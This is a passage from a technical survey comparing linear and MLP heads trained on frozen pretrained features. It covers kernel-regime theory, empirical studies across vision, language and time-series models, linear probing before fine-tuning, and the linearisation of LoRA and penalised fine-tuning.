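d_eff = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

Misiakiewicz and Montanari use the same ratio as an effective rank in their analysis of overfitting. The ratio equals d for isotropic features. If the centred vectors have similar lengths, it is about one over the average squared cosine between pairs of them, so the 2,000 labelled photographs are enough to estimate it.

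Suppose, for illustration, that the variance along direction i is proportional to 1/i. Then d_eff is about 32 instead of 768, and 32 dimensions have only about 32²/2 ≈ 500 quadratic patterns, fewer than the number of labels. If the features are also Gaussian, the i-th linear pattern has an eigenvalue of about 277/i in the kernel table. The square of the leading direction has an eigenvalue of about 37, so a lazy head learns that square faster than the eighth linear direction. More than 100 quadratic patterns, none of which a linear head can learn, have eigenvalues above 0.68.

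By the same rough count, the number of quadratic patterns equals 2,000 when d_eff is about 63. With 2,000 labels, a lazy MLP head should therefore behave like a ridge-penalised linear head if d_eff is far above 63, but the two can differ if d_eff is well below 63 and the labels contain quadratic structure. The count is crude because d_eff reduces a whole spectrum to one number.

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues give a synthetic example in which the equivalence fails. They drew 2,000-dimensional inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians, each confined to 200 dimensions, so the data spanned only 400 dimensions. The kernel method came close to the best possible error, and the linear model did clearly worse. El Karoui warns that his data model produces vectors that are nearly orthogonal and equally long, and that real datasets may not have these properties.

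High-dimensional noise doesn't restore the equivalence if the signal has few dimensions. According to *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010), the kernel matrix of signal plus noise approaches that of the signal alone with a shifted diagonal. The noise acts like an extra ridge penalty, and the kernel remains nonlinear in the signal. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) reviews earlier work showing that the eigenvalues depend on the whole kernel function when the dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows.

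Clusters in the data cause a similar failure. Two photographs of the same kind of object may have a cosine u of 0.9. At that value the ReLU kernel is 1.68, while its linear approximation 1/π + u is 1.22. In such a dataset, many off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are far from the linear formula.

A shared mean is less of a problem. The earlier estimates for the running head assumed that the cosines cluster around 0.5, which happens if every feature vector contains the same large component. If the rest of each vector is isotropic, we can expand K(u) around 0.5 instead of 0. The slope there is 1.52 and the implicit ridge is 0.30, so the MLP head is still equivalent to a linear head on centred features, but with a ridge of 0.30/1.52 ≈ 0.20 instead of the 0.68 that applies when the MLP head's own inputs are centred.

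Feature variances also matter outside the lazy regime. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) trained heads with one hidden layer on Gaussian data with unequal variances. A small system of equations predicted well how long the heads took to learn a pattern. According to these equations, halving a feature's variance multiplies the learning time by about 1.4 for a linear pattern and by 2 for the feature's square. In the lazy regime, the same change multiplies these times by 2 and 4. Quadratic patterns in low-variance directions are slow to learn in both regimes, but the slowdown is smaller when the hidden layer adapts.

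### One large step on the hidden layer

Even with isotropic features and few labels, an MLP head can outperform every linear head if it leaves the lazy regime. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) show in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that one gradient step on the hidden weights can be enough. They let the number of examples n, the number of features d and the number of neurons m grow in proportion, with Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation. The head is f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), with output weights aⱼ of size 1/√m, so its starting output is close to zero. After the gradient step, they refit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples.

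Because the starting output is close to zero, the residuals in the first step are essentially the labels. The gradient for neuron j is then an average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples, weighted by aⱼ and by the slope of the activation. Replacing that slope by its mean μ₁ gives

wⱼ → wⱼ + η μ₁ aⱼ β,  β = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

All neurons move along the same vector β, which estimates the linear part of the target function. They move by different amounts, some in the direction of β and some in the opposite direction. For 2,000 photographs with 768 isotropic features, the cosine between β and the true linear direction is about 0.75 if half of the variance in the ratings is linear in the features.

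The effect depends on the step size. If η stays constant as the network grows, the input to each neuron changes by only about 1/√m. Ba and colleagues prove that the refitted head then improves on random features but still can't beat the best linear model. If η grows like √m, the input to each neuron changes by a fixed amount. The hidden layer then computes many different nonlinear functions of β · x mixed with random projections, and the output layer can combine them into a curve along β without a search among 295,295 quadratic patterns. For certain targets g(θ · x), which vary only along one direction θ, the head then has lower error than every linear model, ridge regression on the starting tangent kernel, and a wide class of other fixed kernels.

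The large step matches the maximal update rule of Yang and Hu, under which neurons move this far in ordinary training. Under the NTK rule, a step this large makes gradient descent unstable. For the running head with isotropic features and the summed squared loss, changing the neurons' inputs by an order-one amount in the first step needs a step size of about 18, while the largest stable step size is about 0.003.

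The first step helps only if the target has a linear part. The product of two centred, independent features, a smooth relative of the XOR pattern, has no linear part, so β contains only noise and the step gives no useful direction. Ba and colleagues note that gradient descent can need a long initial search for such targets. Adding a linear term speeds up the search. On targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂, Turnbull and colleagues saw the loss fall in two stages, as the network learned first the linear term and then the product.

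## Linear and MLP heads compared on real frozen features

In theory, a lazy MLP head and a ridge-penalised linear head agree when labels are few and the features vary in many directions. Pretrained features rarely vary equally in all directions, so we can't tell from theory alone whether the two heads differ in practice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained linear heads and either MLP or kernel heads on the same frozen features. The gap between their scores ranges from slightly below zero to about 60 percentage points, depending on the number of examples, the layer that supplies the features, the extractor's pretraining and the task.

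### The number of examples

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* compared linear and MLP heads on hidden states from six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was given a maths question and one wrong answer, and the head predicted which of 23 misconceptions led to that answer. The head's input was the hidden state at the last token, which had 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. The linear head was logistic regression, and the MLP head had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each model was also tested with the answer left out of the prompt, which made 12 comparisons in total.

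On the misconception task, with 565 examples, the MLP head had a lower macro-F1 than the linear head in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples and 25 maths concepts as labels, the MLP head had a higher macro-F1 in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, the linear head scored 0.389 on the misconceptions and the MLP head 0.366, while on the concepts they scored 0.755 and 0.774. Chance is about 0.04 on both tasks.

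Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 452 training examples on the small dataset, far fewer than the number of features, and about 12,300 on the large one. This fits the expectation that an MLP head needs many labels before its nonlinearity helps, but the two datasets differ in other ways too. The misconception test covers only topics absent from the training data, which is harder than answering new questions on familiar topics. The 15,384 examples also come from just 3,846 questions, each contributing four wrong answers with the same label. When the prompt leaves the answer out, those four examples have identical features.

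The gaps are also small compared with the variation in scores between folds, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.09 on the small dataset and 0.053 on the large one. The 12 comparisons on each dataset use the same questions, so their agreement in sign is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 12 independent tests would be.

Mohammadigohari and Mücke (2026) varied the number of labels on each task in *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations*. They fitted ridge regression (the linear head) and four kinds of kernel ridge regression to 512 features per image from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using 500 and then 1,000 labels. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use). The table shows the linear head's accuracy in percent and each kernel head's gain over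 it in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Labels | Linear head | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel | Lévy–Brownian kernel | Additive Brownian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 77.17 | +0.47 | +0.71 | +0.65 | −0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 79.63 | +0.90 | +1.05 | +1.03 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 38.64 | +0.59 | +0.94 | +1.29 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 45.41 | +1.14 | +1.69 | +1.90 | +0.27 |
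| EuroSAT | 500 | 89.29 | +0.05 | +0.85 | +1.23 | +0.06 |
| EuroSAT | 1,000 | 90.58 | +0.91 | +1.13 | +1.32 | 0.00 |

Doubling the labels increased the gain of the Gaussian, Laplace and Lévy–Brownian heads on every dataset. The additive kernel sums a separate kernel for each feature, so its head can respond nonlinearly to individual features but can't model interactions between them. This head gained almost nothing, which suggests that the useful nonlinear patterns involve several features at once.

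Mohammadigohari and Mücke trained no MLP head on these features, but the Lévy–Brownian kernel is a reasonable stand-in for a lazy one. It is

K(z, z′) = (‖z‖ + ‖z′‖ − ‖z − z′‖)/2

which equals 1 − √((1 − u)/2) for feature vectors of length 1 with cosine u. Near u = 1 it falls off like the square root of 1 − u, as the hidden-layer part of the ReLU head's tangent kernel does. Both kernels therefore separate near-duplicates much better than a linear head. Of all the comparisons here, this one is closest to the running example of 2,000 photographs, and it suggests that a lazy MLP head would gain a point or two of accuracy there.

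The kernel heads' implicit ridge can't explain these gains, because Mohammadigohari and Mücke tuned the penalty of every head, including the linear one. They chose the penalties by generalised cross-validation, which estimates the test error from the training data alone.

### The layer that supplies the features

The largest gap between linear and MLP heads appears in a time-series forecasting study, *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The extractor, PatchTST, cuts a series into patches of 16 consecutive values and maps each patch to a feature vector with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Later layers apply attention, which mixes information between patches, and feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately. Kim and Kim froze trained models, then trained linear and MLP heads to sort patches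 into four equal groups by variance, roughness or evenness of the frequency spectrum. Both heads trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32,768 patches, and the MLP head had 128 hidden neurons.

On the first feature vectors, before any attention, the linear head scored 30% to 42% across four datasets and the MLP head scored 91% to 99%. Chance is 25%. None of the three quantities is a linear function of the patch, and an affine map can't make them linear. The variance, for example, stays the same if every value in the patch changes sign. When the label was whether the patch rises or falls, which depends on the sign of a linear function, both heads scored at least 97.9%.

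Apart from a vector that marks each embedding's position, these features also vary in only 16 directions, and 16 dimensions have only 136 quadratic patterns. With so many training patches, an MLP head can learn them all.

The first feed-forward block raised the linear head's score by 2.9 to 34.5 points, while the MLP head's score changed by at most 1.4. After that block, the linear head averaged about 64% over eight datasets, still below the MLP head. The network had already computed some of the nonlinear features that the MLP head would otherwise compute.

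The gap between the heads also shrinks with depth in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions, but for a different reason. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, generated captions from image annotations and trained heads on features from CLIP's text encoder to name the spatial relation ("on", "behind") or the colour in a caption. They then changed that one word and checked whether the head predicted the new one. The spatial heads trained on 1,196 captions with 16 relations, and the colour heads on 1,918 captions with 12 colours. The MLP head had hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. They report accuracy minus chance. With chance added back, the percentages of correct answers are:

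| Task and head | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 (last) | Word counts instead of CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation, linear | 11 | 17 | 12 | 13 | 42 |
| Spatial relation, MLP | 28 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 28 |
| Colour, linear | 12 | 11 | 11 | 38 | 44 |
| Colour, MLP | 18 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 34 |

For spatial relations, the MLP head leads the linear head by 17 points at layer 2 but by only 2 at the last layer, because the MLP head's score falls by almost half while the linear head's barely changes. In PatchTST, the gap narrowed because the linear head's score rose towards the MLP head's, which stayed high. A small gap at a late layer can therefore mean either that the network has made the information easy for a linear head to read, or that the information is largely gone from the features.

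Garg and Shani read each caption's features at the end-of-text token. Switching to the tokens of the changed word raised the linear head's accuracy on spatial relations from about 13% to over 99%, averaged over five random splits. Replacing the linear head with an MLP added only about 2 points at the last layer. The large gain is unsurprising because those tokens contain the answer, but it shows that the choice of which token to read, or whether to average over tokens, can matter far more than the choice of head.

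### The pretraining objective

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared four image extractors on one task. Their images show abstract shapes with two labelled attributes, each with 14 possible values. They trained heads on some of the 196 combinations of values and tested them only on the rest. The MLP head had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The table gives the linear head's accuracy, averaged over the two attributes, when different shares of the combinations were used for training. The number in brackets is the MLP head's accuracy minus the linear head's.

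| Extractor | Pretraining | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet class labels | 0.59 (−0.04) | 0.67 (−0.02) | 0.75 (0.00) | 0.79 (+0.03) |
| ResNet-50 | DINO, no labels | 0.60 (+0.07) | 0.71 (+0.09) | 0.76 (+0.12) | 0.80 (+0.12) |
| ViT-Large | DINO (second version), no labels | 0.68 (+0.02) | 0.78 (+0.05) | 0.84 (+0.07) | 0.86 (+0.09) |
| ViT-Large | CLIP, images and captions | 0.61 (+0.03) | 0.70 (+0.04) | 0.75 (+0.04) | 0.76 (+0.08) |

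The two ResNet-50 rows are the most informative because they share an architecture. With 93% of the combinations in training, their linear heads scored 0.79 and 0.80, and their MLP heads scored 0.82 and 0.92. So we can't infer how much an MLP head would add from a linear head's score.

A possible reason is that pretraining on class labels favours features that a linear head can use, whereas DINO trains its extractor through an MLP. CLIP fits this explanation poorly, because it compares images and captions after a linear map, yet the MLP head still gained 0.08 on its features. Four extractors and one artificial task are too few to settle the question.

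For all four extractors, the MLP head's advantage over the linear head grew with the share of combinations in training. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it rose from −0.04 to 0.03. An MLP head can fit rules that hold only for the combinations it has seen, which hurts when it has seen few of them.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that a linear head is enough under certain conditions. If the feature vector is a sum of one vector for each attribute value, and these vectors are as linearly independent as the model allows, then training on two combinations per value, here 28 of the 196, is enough for a linear classifier to get every unseen combination right. The actual linear heads scored at most 0.86 after training on 182 combinations, so the pretrained features only partly have this structure.

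### Unequal tuning and selection

In principle an MLP head should never lose to a linear one. Since σ(v · z) − σ(−v · z) = v · z, two ReLU neurons per output are enough to copy any linear head exactly, and all the MLP heads above are wide enough for that. Whenever an MLP head scores lower, the cause is its training or overfitting. Small gaps in either direction may therefore reflect how each study trained and selected its heads:

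| Study | Linear head | Other head | How the reported score was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anticipating Errors* | Logistic regression with a fixed penalty | MLP, 20 passes through the data, dropout | Best layer on the test folds |
| Uselis and colleagues | Adam, 100 passes | MLP, same training | Best checkpoint on the test data |
| Kim and Kim | Adam, 30,000 steps | MLP, same training | Best of 60 test evaluations |
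| Garg and Shani | Logistic regression with a penalty | MLP, early stopping on a fifth of the training captions | Scores for each layer, one split |
| Mohammadigohari and Mücke | Ridge regression with a tuned penalty | Kernel heads with a tuned penalty | Mean of five seeds, no selection on test data |

The misconception study fixes the number of passes through the data, so larger datasets get more training steps. With batches of 64, the MLP head trains for about 160 steps on the small dataset and about 3,900 on the large one, so its better results on the large dataset could come from longer training as well as from more examples. For Gemma-2-2B, the MLP head also has about 298,000 weights for 452 training examples, with no early stopping and only light regularisation. The linear head's 53,000 weights are also more than enough to overfit, but logistic regression has a single best solution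 and a stronger penalty limits the overfitting.

Early stopping can also hurt the MLP head by reducing its training data. Garg and Shani set aside a fifth of the training captions to decide when to stop, so their MLP head learned spatial relations from about 960 captions, while the linear head learned from all 1,196. This may partly explain why the MLP head did worse than logistic regression trained on plain word counts, by 14 points for spatial relations and 10 for colours.

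Choosing the best checkpoint or layer on test data inflates every score, and it inflates noisier scores more. Uselis and colleagues did this deliberately to give every extractor its best chance. It amounts to early stopping with access to the test labels, which probably helps the MLP head more because that head overfits more easily. This selection could explain some of a gap of 0.03, but hardly one of 0.12. The gap of about 60 points in Kim and Kim's experiment is far too large for it to explain.

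Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, with up to 1,000 labelled examples. They chose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation over a range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, and the layer on a validation set separate from the test set. They didn't train MLP heads, but the same procedure would work for choosing an MLP head's width, weight decay and stopping time. Tuning both heads this way would make a comparison fairer, but none of the four MLP comparisons above did so.

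### The depth and width of the head

These studies provide little evidence about how the gap depends on the size of the head. The misconception study and Kim and Kim each used one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and Garg and Shani used one network with two hidden layers. Only Uselis and colleagues compared depths, trying no hidden layer, one layer of 512 neurons and two layers of 512. They found that more complex heads gave diminishing returns, but their published table covers only the linear head and the one with two hidden layers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the first hidden layer.

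None of the four studies varied the width while keeping the depth and training procedure fixed. Comparing heads across the studies doesn't isolate the effect of width either, because the features, tasks and selection rules also differ. The theoretical predictions about the depth-to-width ratio and the parameterisation therefore remain untested on these features.

### Equal scores, different predictions

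Two heads with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different examples. Linear heads typically get 43% of examples right in the 23-way misconception task. Two heads with that accuracy could disagree on every example if they were never right on the same one and gave different wrong answers on the 14% that both missed. High accuracy limits the possible disagreement. Two heads that are each right 95% of the time must give the same answer on at least 90% of the examples.

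Even if the two heads predict the same class for every input, they can assign different probabilities, which can lead to different decisions if a user acts only on confident predictions. The studies above compare average scores and don't count how often the two heads agree.

Counting the test examples that exactly one head gets right would also show whether a small gap is real. If they make up a share D of n examples, the difference between the heads' accuracies has a standard error of about √(D/n). For Garg and Shani's 242 spatial test captions, a D of 0.2 would give a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 2-point gap at the last layer, or about five captions, could easily be chance. At layer 2, where the gap is 17 points, the standard error is at most 4 points because D can't exceed 0.39.

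A tie can also depend on the amount of training data. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 features, Uselis and colleagues' linear and MLP heads both scored 0.75 when trained on 75% of the combinations. The linear head scored higher with fewer combinations and the MLP head with more, so the tie is probably where two different learning curves cross, not evidence that the heads learned the same function.

A tie between the MLP and linear heads also doesn't show that the MLP head was lazy. In the misconception study, a head on the 2,304 features of Gemma-2-2B would start with hidden weights of typical size 0.012 under PyTorch's default initialisation. Its optimiser, a variant of Adam, moves each weight by about 0.001 per step early in training, so a dozen steps in a consistent direction move a weight by about its starting size. The head trained for about 160 steps even on the small dataset. It probably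 left the lazy regime, yet it did no better than logistic regression.

A score gap between an MLP head and a linear head doesn't show that the MLP head has left the linear regime. Mohammadigohari and Mücke's kernel heads are exactly linear in their parameters, yet the Lévy–Brownian head outscored ridge regression in all six settings. Testing whether an MLP head is in the linear regime requires comparing it with its own linearised model.

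## When the feature extractor is trained as well

Unfreezing the extractor in the running example raises the number of trained weights from 787,456 to about 86.6 million. We can still compare the trained network with its linearised model, but that model is now an expansion around the extractor's pretrained weights as well as the head's weights.

### Linearising around pretrained weights

Take a linear head, f(x) = v · φ(x; ψ), where ψ stands for the extractor's weights. With a subscript 0 for the values at the start of fine-tuning, the linearised network is

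f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + Δv · φ₀(x) + v₀ · (∂φ₀(x)/∂ψ) Δψ

The second term uses the 768 frozen features of the linear probe. The third uses 85.8 million more, one for each extractor weight. The linearised network can therefore give different answers for two photographs with identical features, as long as their gradients differ, which no head on φ(x) can do.

Its tangent kernel is a sum of two parts:

K(x, x′) = φ₀(x) · φ₀(x′) + v₀ᵀ Θ(x, x′) v₀

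The first part comes from the head and the second from the feature extractor. In the second, Θ is a 768 × 768 matrix of inner products between the gradients of individual features at x and at x′. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) derives this split for classifiers with several outputs and a constant term. If v₀ doubles, the extractor's part quadruples and the head's part does not change. The features move in proportion to Θv₀, so for the same errors they move only twice as far.

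For an MLP head, the gradient of the head's output with respect to the features replaces v₀. In the 1,024-neuron head with multiplier √(2/m), this gradient typically has length √768 ≈ 28 at random initialisation, because each neuron has 768 random input weights. The extractor therefore receives large, essentially random updates.

The two ways of removing the starting output are no longer interchangeable. Subtracting f(x; θ₀) keeps the extractor's part of the kernel, while symmetrised twins in the head cancel that part at the start of training, just as duplicating only the last hidden layer cancels the contribution of earlier layers. Duplicating the whole network avoids this cancellation but requires a second copy of the extractor.

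### What a random head does to good features

A small example shows how much the starting head matters. The extractor is linear, φ(x) = Bx, and the inputs are two photographs, A and B, represented by orthogonal vectors of length 1. Pretraining has given both photographs the same feature vector, (1, 0). Only photograph A has a label, which is 1, but the model should also output 1 for photograph B. The table compares four starting heads, each trained by gradient flow on squared loss until the model fits photograph A exactly.

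| Starting head v₀ | Head's share of the kernel for A | Distance A's features move | Prediction for B, linearised | Prediction for B, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100% | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| (0, 1), random | 50% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| (0, 10), random and large | 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0), after linear probing | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When gradient descent fits A's label, it changes B's features in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero. A's features do change, so the head does only part of the fitting, and B's output changes only through the head. In the third row, the kernel is almost 100 times the inner product of the raw inputs, so the network behaves as if it had never been pretrained.

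Kumar and colleagues (2022) called this effect feature distortion. They studied a two-layer linear network and assumed that the pretrained features are already right for the new task. In that setting, training the head before fine-tuning the whole network works better than fine-tuning from a random head. Tomihari and Sato use the tangent kernel to recover the central lemma, that a linear extractor's features do not change for any input orthogonal to all training inputs.

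Distortion isn't evidence that the network has left the lazy regime. In the second and third rows, the linearised model predicts nearly the whole loss of accuracy on B. The linearised model fails in the first row because the head starts at zero, which makes it a linear probe whose extractor never moves, while the real extractor starts moving as soon as the head has grown.

### Probing first, and for how long

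Linear probing before fine-tuning leaves smaller errors for the extractor to correct and a head that points in a useful direction. Tomihari and Sato add that, under cross-entropy, probing also increases the head's norm. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found that the norm grew much more during probing than during full fine-tuning. They argue that a larger norm lets small feature changes produce large output changes, so the features need to move less.

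The table only partly supports this reasoning. Increasing the length of a random head from 1 to 10 cuts the feature movement from 0.47 to 0.10, but B's prediction gets worse. Small feature changes are reassuring only when the head already points in the right direction, as it should after probing. Tomihari and Sato point out that the longer head also makes the probabilities less well calibrated. Dividing all logits by one suitably chosen constant corrects this.

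Whether to probe until the head converges depends on how good the features are. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that the features are perfect. They write the change in a feature vector during one step as a product of three factors: the extractor's tangent kernel, the gradient of the head's output with respect to the features, and the difference between the label and the predicted probabilities. They call the last factor the "energy" of the update, and show that its average size at the start of fine-tuning bounds the average movement of the features, up to a constant. The bound is loose and relies on approximations.

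For two classes, a head that predicts 50% for everything has an energy of 0.71 per example. One that gives the correct class 95% has 0.07, so the bound on the movement is ten times smaller. Ren and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- With a random head, the features change a lot and in directions that are hard to predict, because the head itself turns quickly in the first updates.
- After moderate probing, the features mostly stretch along their original directions, which can separate classes that used to overlap.
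- After probing to convergence, the features hardly change.

In their example, a network was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the image dataset STL10, and validation accuracy was highest when probing stopped before the head converged. They also suggest label smoothing during probing, which leaves some energy for fine-tuning, and reinitialising the last layers of the extractor and treating them as part of the head. Someone who wants linear theory to apply should probe longer than someone who only wants accuracy and suspects the features need improving.

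### Language models with and without a new head

A language model can sometimes classify text without a new head. For a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Malladi and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning resembles kernel regression depends largely on whether it uses a prompt like this or a new head.

Their theorem explains why. It assumes that wider pretrained models solve the prompted task better and better, so that the slope of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero as width goes to infinity. Under this assumption, fine-tuning keeps the network close to its linearisation and its gradient features nearly fixed. A random head can't satisfy the assumption, because it starts with large errors however good the extractor is. The laziness criterion κ also falls as the starting error falls, because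 it is proportional to that error.

They tested RoBERTa-base, a masked language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, using five random subsets of each. Three checks defined kernel behaviour:

- Kernel regression on the pretrained gradients reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score.
- The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
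- The kernel's entries change by an average relative distance of less than 2.

Kernel regression could match fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour consistently. With 64 examples per class on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent scored 89.7% and kernel regression scored 89.2%. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, fine-tuning scored 93.2% and kernel regression scored 77.8%. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gives the model little information about the task.

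Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and they are generous. A linearised model can pass the second check while missing nearly half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and a kernel would pass the third even if all its entries had doubled. These results show that the linear approximation captures much of few-shot fine-tuning on suitable tasks, but not that it predicts individual outputs accurately.

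Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it trailed by 3 points with a prompt. The difference remained even though the new head in the runs without a prompt started from the linear probing solution.

On AG News, a news-topic task, the kernel matched Adam fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned network did not stay near its linearisation. Malladi and colleagues attribute this departure to the step size, which their search selected for accuracy. They also derive a different kernel for Adam, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), because early Adam updates depend mainly on the signs of the gradient entries. This kernel describes only the early stage of training.

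Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove a linearisation result for transformers without assuming that the pretrained model nearly solves the task. The linearisation error shrinks like one over the square root of the embedding dimension. The result requires a step size inversely proportional to that dimension and attention scores divided by the key dimension instead of its usual square root. It also assumes that pretraining began from Gaussian weights, and the proof extends the smoothness of the Jacobian from there to the pretrained weights. That extension is most plausible if pretraining moved the weights little, which is unlikely for an extractor with useful features.

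### LoRA

Many practitioners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces each pretrained weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where A and B are thin matrices of rank r, and trains only A and B. One starts at random values and the other at zero, so the network starts unchanged.

At this initialization, only the factor that starts at zero has a non-zero gradient, and that gradient is a random projection of the full gradient for W. Malladi and colleagues use this to show that the LoRA kernel approximates the kernel of full fine-tuning if the rank is large enough. Rank 8 is small for this purpose. When the gradient for a single matrix has rank one, the projection multiplies its squared length by a random factor with a standard deviation of √(2/8), or 50%. Errors from different layers partly average out, but the two kernels can still differ noticeably.

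*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) gives the exact solutions for one layer in the linearised model. Let J be the matrix of gradients for the training examples and Z the errors of the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning with squared loss ends at the update J⁺Z, where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, and LoRA ends at the corresponding solution for a restricted matrix J_L. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix at rank 8 with the usual initialisation, J_L has at most 6,144 independent directions, compared with up to 589,824 for J.

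The two sets of final predictions on the training examples differ by (Π − Π_L)Z, where Π and Π_L project onto the column spaces of J and J_L. If both tables can fit all 2,000 labels, this difference is zero, but the predictions on new photographs can still differ because the two solutions use different features. Zheng and Proutiere choose the starting A and B so that J_L keeps the directions that affect the training predictions most.

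### A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to force LoRA fine-tuning into the linear regime by adding ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. They trained RoBERTa-base with rank 8, cross-entropy and AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, and applied the penalty only where it would not work against progress on the loss. For several values of λ they compared the fine-tuned model with its linearisation at one point in training. The results on SST-2 include:

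| Penalty λ | Distance from the pretrained weights | Gap between the outputs of the two models | KL divergence between their predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 0.560 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

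The KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are. A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their starting values, but the gap between the two models did not follow the same order. The gap was largest at λ = 0.1 and was 18% smaller with no penalty, even though the weights then moved 59% further. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap was 1.06 at λ = 50 and 1.47 at λ = 0, and it also rose and fell in between. How far the weights move is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

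Even at λ = 50, the two models disagree considerably. Their divergence of 0.32 is roughly that between a 95% prediction and a 61% one. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 3.7 points compared with the best setting.

Their theorem bounds the gap for squared loss and gradient flow, with the same ingredients as the general error bounds for lazy training: the starting error ‖r₀‖, the largest gradient Lip(f) and the curvature Lip(∇f). After time t,

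gap ≤ 2 Lip(f)² ‖r₀‖ (4 Lip(∇f) ‖r₀‖/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

If the model is exactly linear in its weights, Lip(∇f) is zero and the gap should be zero. But the bound is still positive because of the "+ 1" in the middle bracket.

This happens because the proof compares a fine-tuned model trained with the penalty to a linearised model trained without it. Subtracting their equations of motion leaves a term from the change in the kernel, which vanishes for a linear model, and a term of size λ Lip(f)‖θ − θ₀‖ from the penalty, which remains. The penalty term isn't due to loose estimates, since the two models do end up in different places.

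A penalty on only one model can create a gap even when both models are linear. Let f = w, with target 1, initial value 0 and loss (f − 1)². At t = 1, the unpenalised model has reached 0.86 and the one with λ = 50 has reached 0.04. The gap is 0.83, and the bound is 1.96. Applying the penalty to both models removes the extra term, because the two equations are then identical for a linear model. This is also the natural comparison, since the kernel regression that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use later in their analysis includes a ridge penalty.

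If the linearised models in the experiment also trained without the penalty, part of each measured gap comes from the penalty itself. That could help explain why the gap rises between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, but not why it falls again for larger λ, because in a linear model this effect would keep growing with λ.

### Which scales keep pretrained features fixed

Theory from 2025 and 2026 gives pretraining and fine-tuning separate scales. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, divide the network's output by γ₁ during pretraining and by γ₂ during fine-tuning, so 1/γ₂ corresponds to the output scale α. At infinite width under the maximal update rule, as γ₂ goes to zero, the hidden features stay fixed at their pretrained values and fine-tuning becomes kernel regression.

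Whether fixed features are good enough depends on the first stage. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited pretraining data, they find that pretraining stretches the kernel along the direction of the source task by an amount χ = √(1 + γ₁²) − 1. Let ν < 1 be the number of new labels per input dimension and ρ the cosine between the source and target directions. The test error of a linear readout on the frozen features is then

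(1 − ν) [1 − ρ² (1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

Without pretraining, the error would be 1 − ν. For ρ = 0.8, ν = 0.5 and χ = 1 (γ₁ ≈ 1.7), pretraining lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.32.

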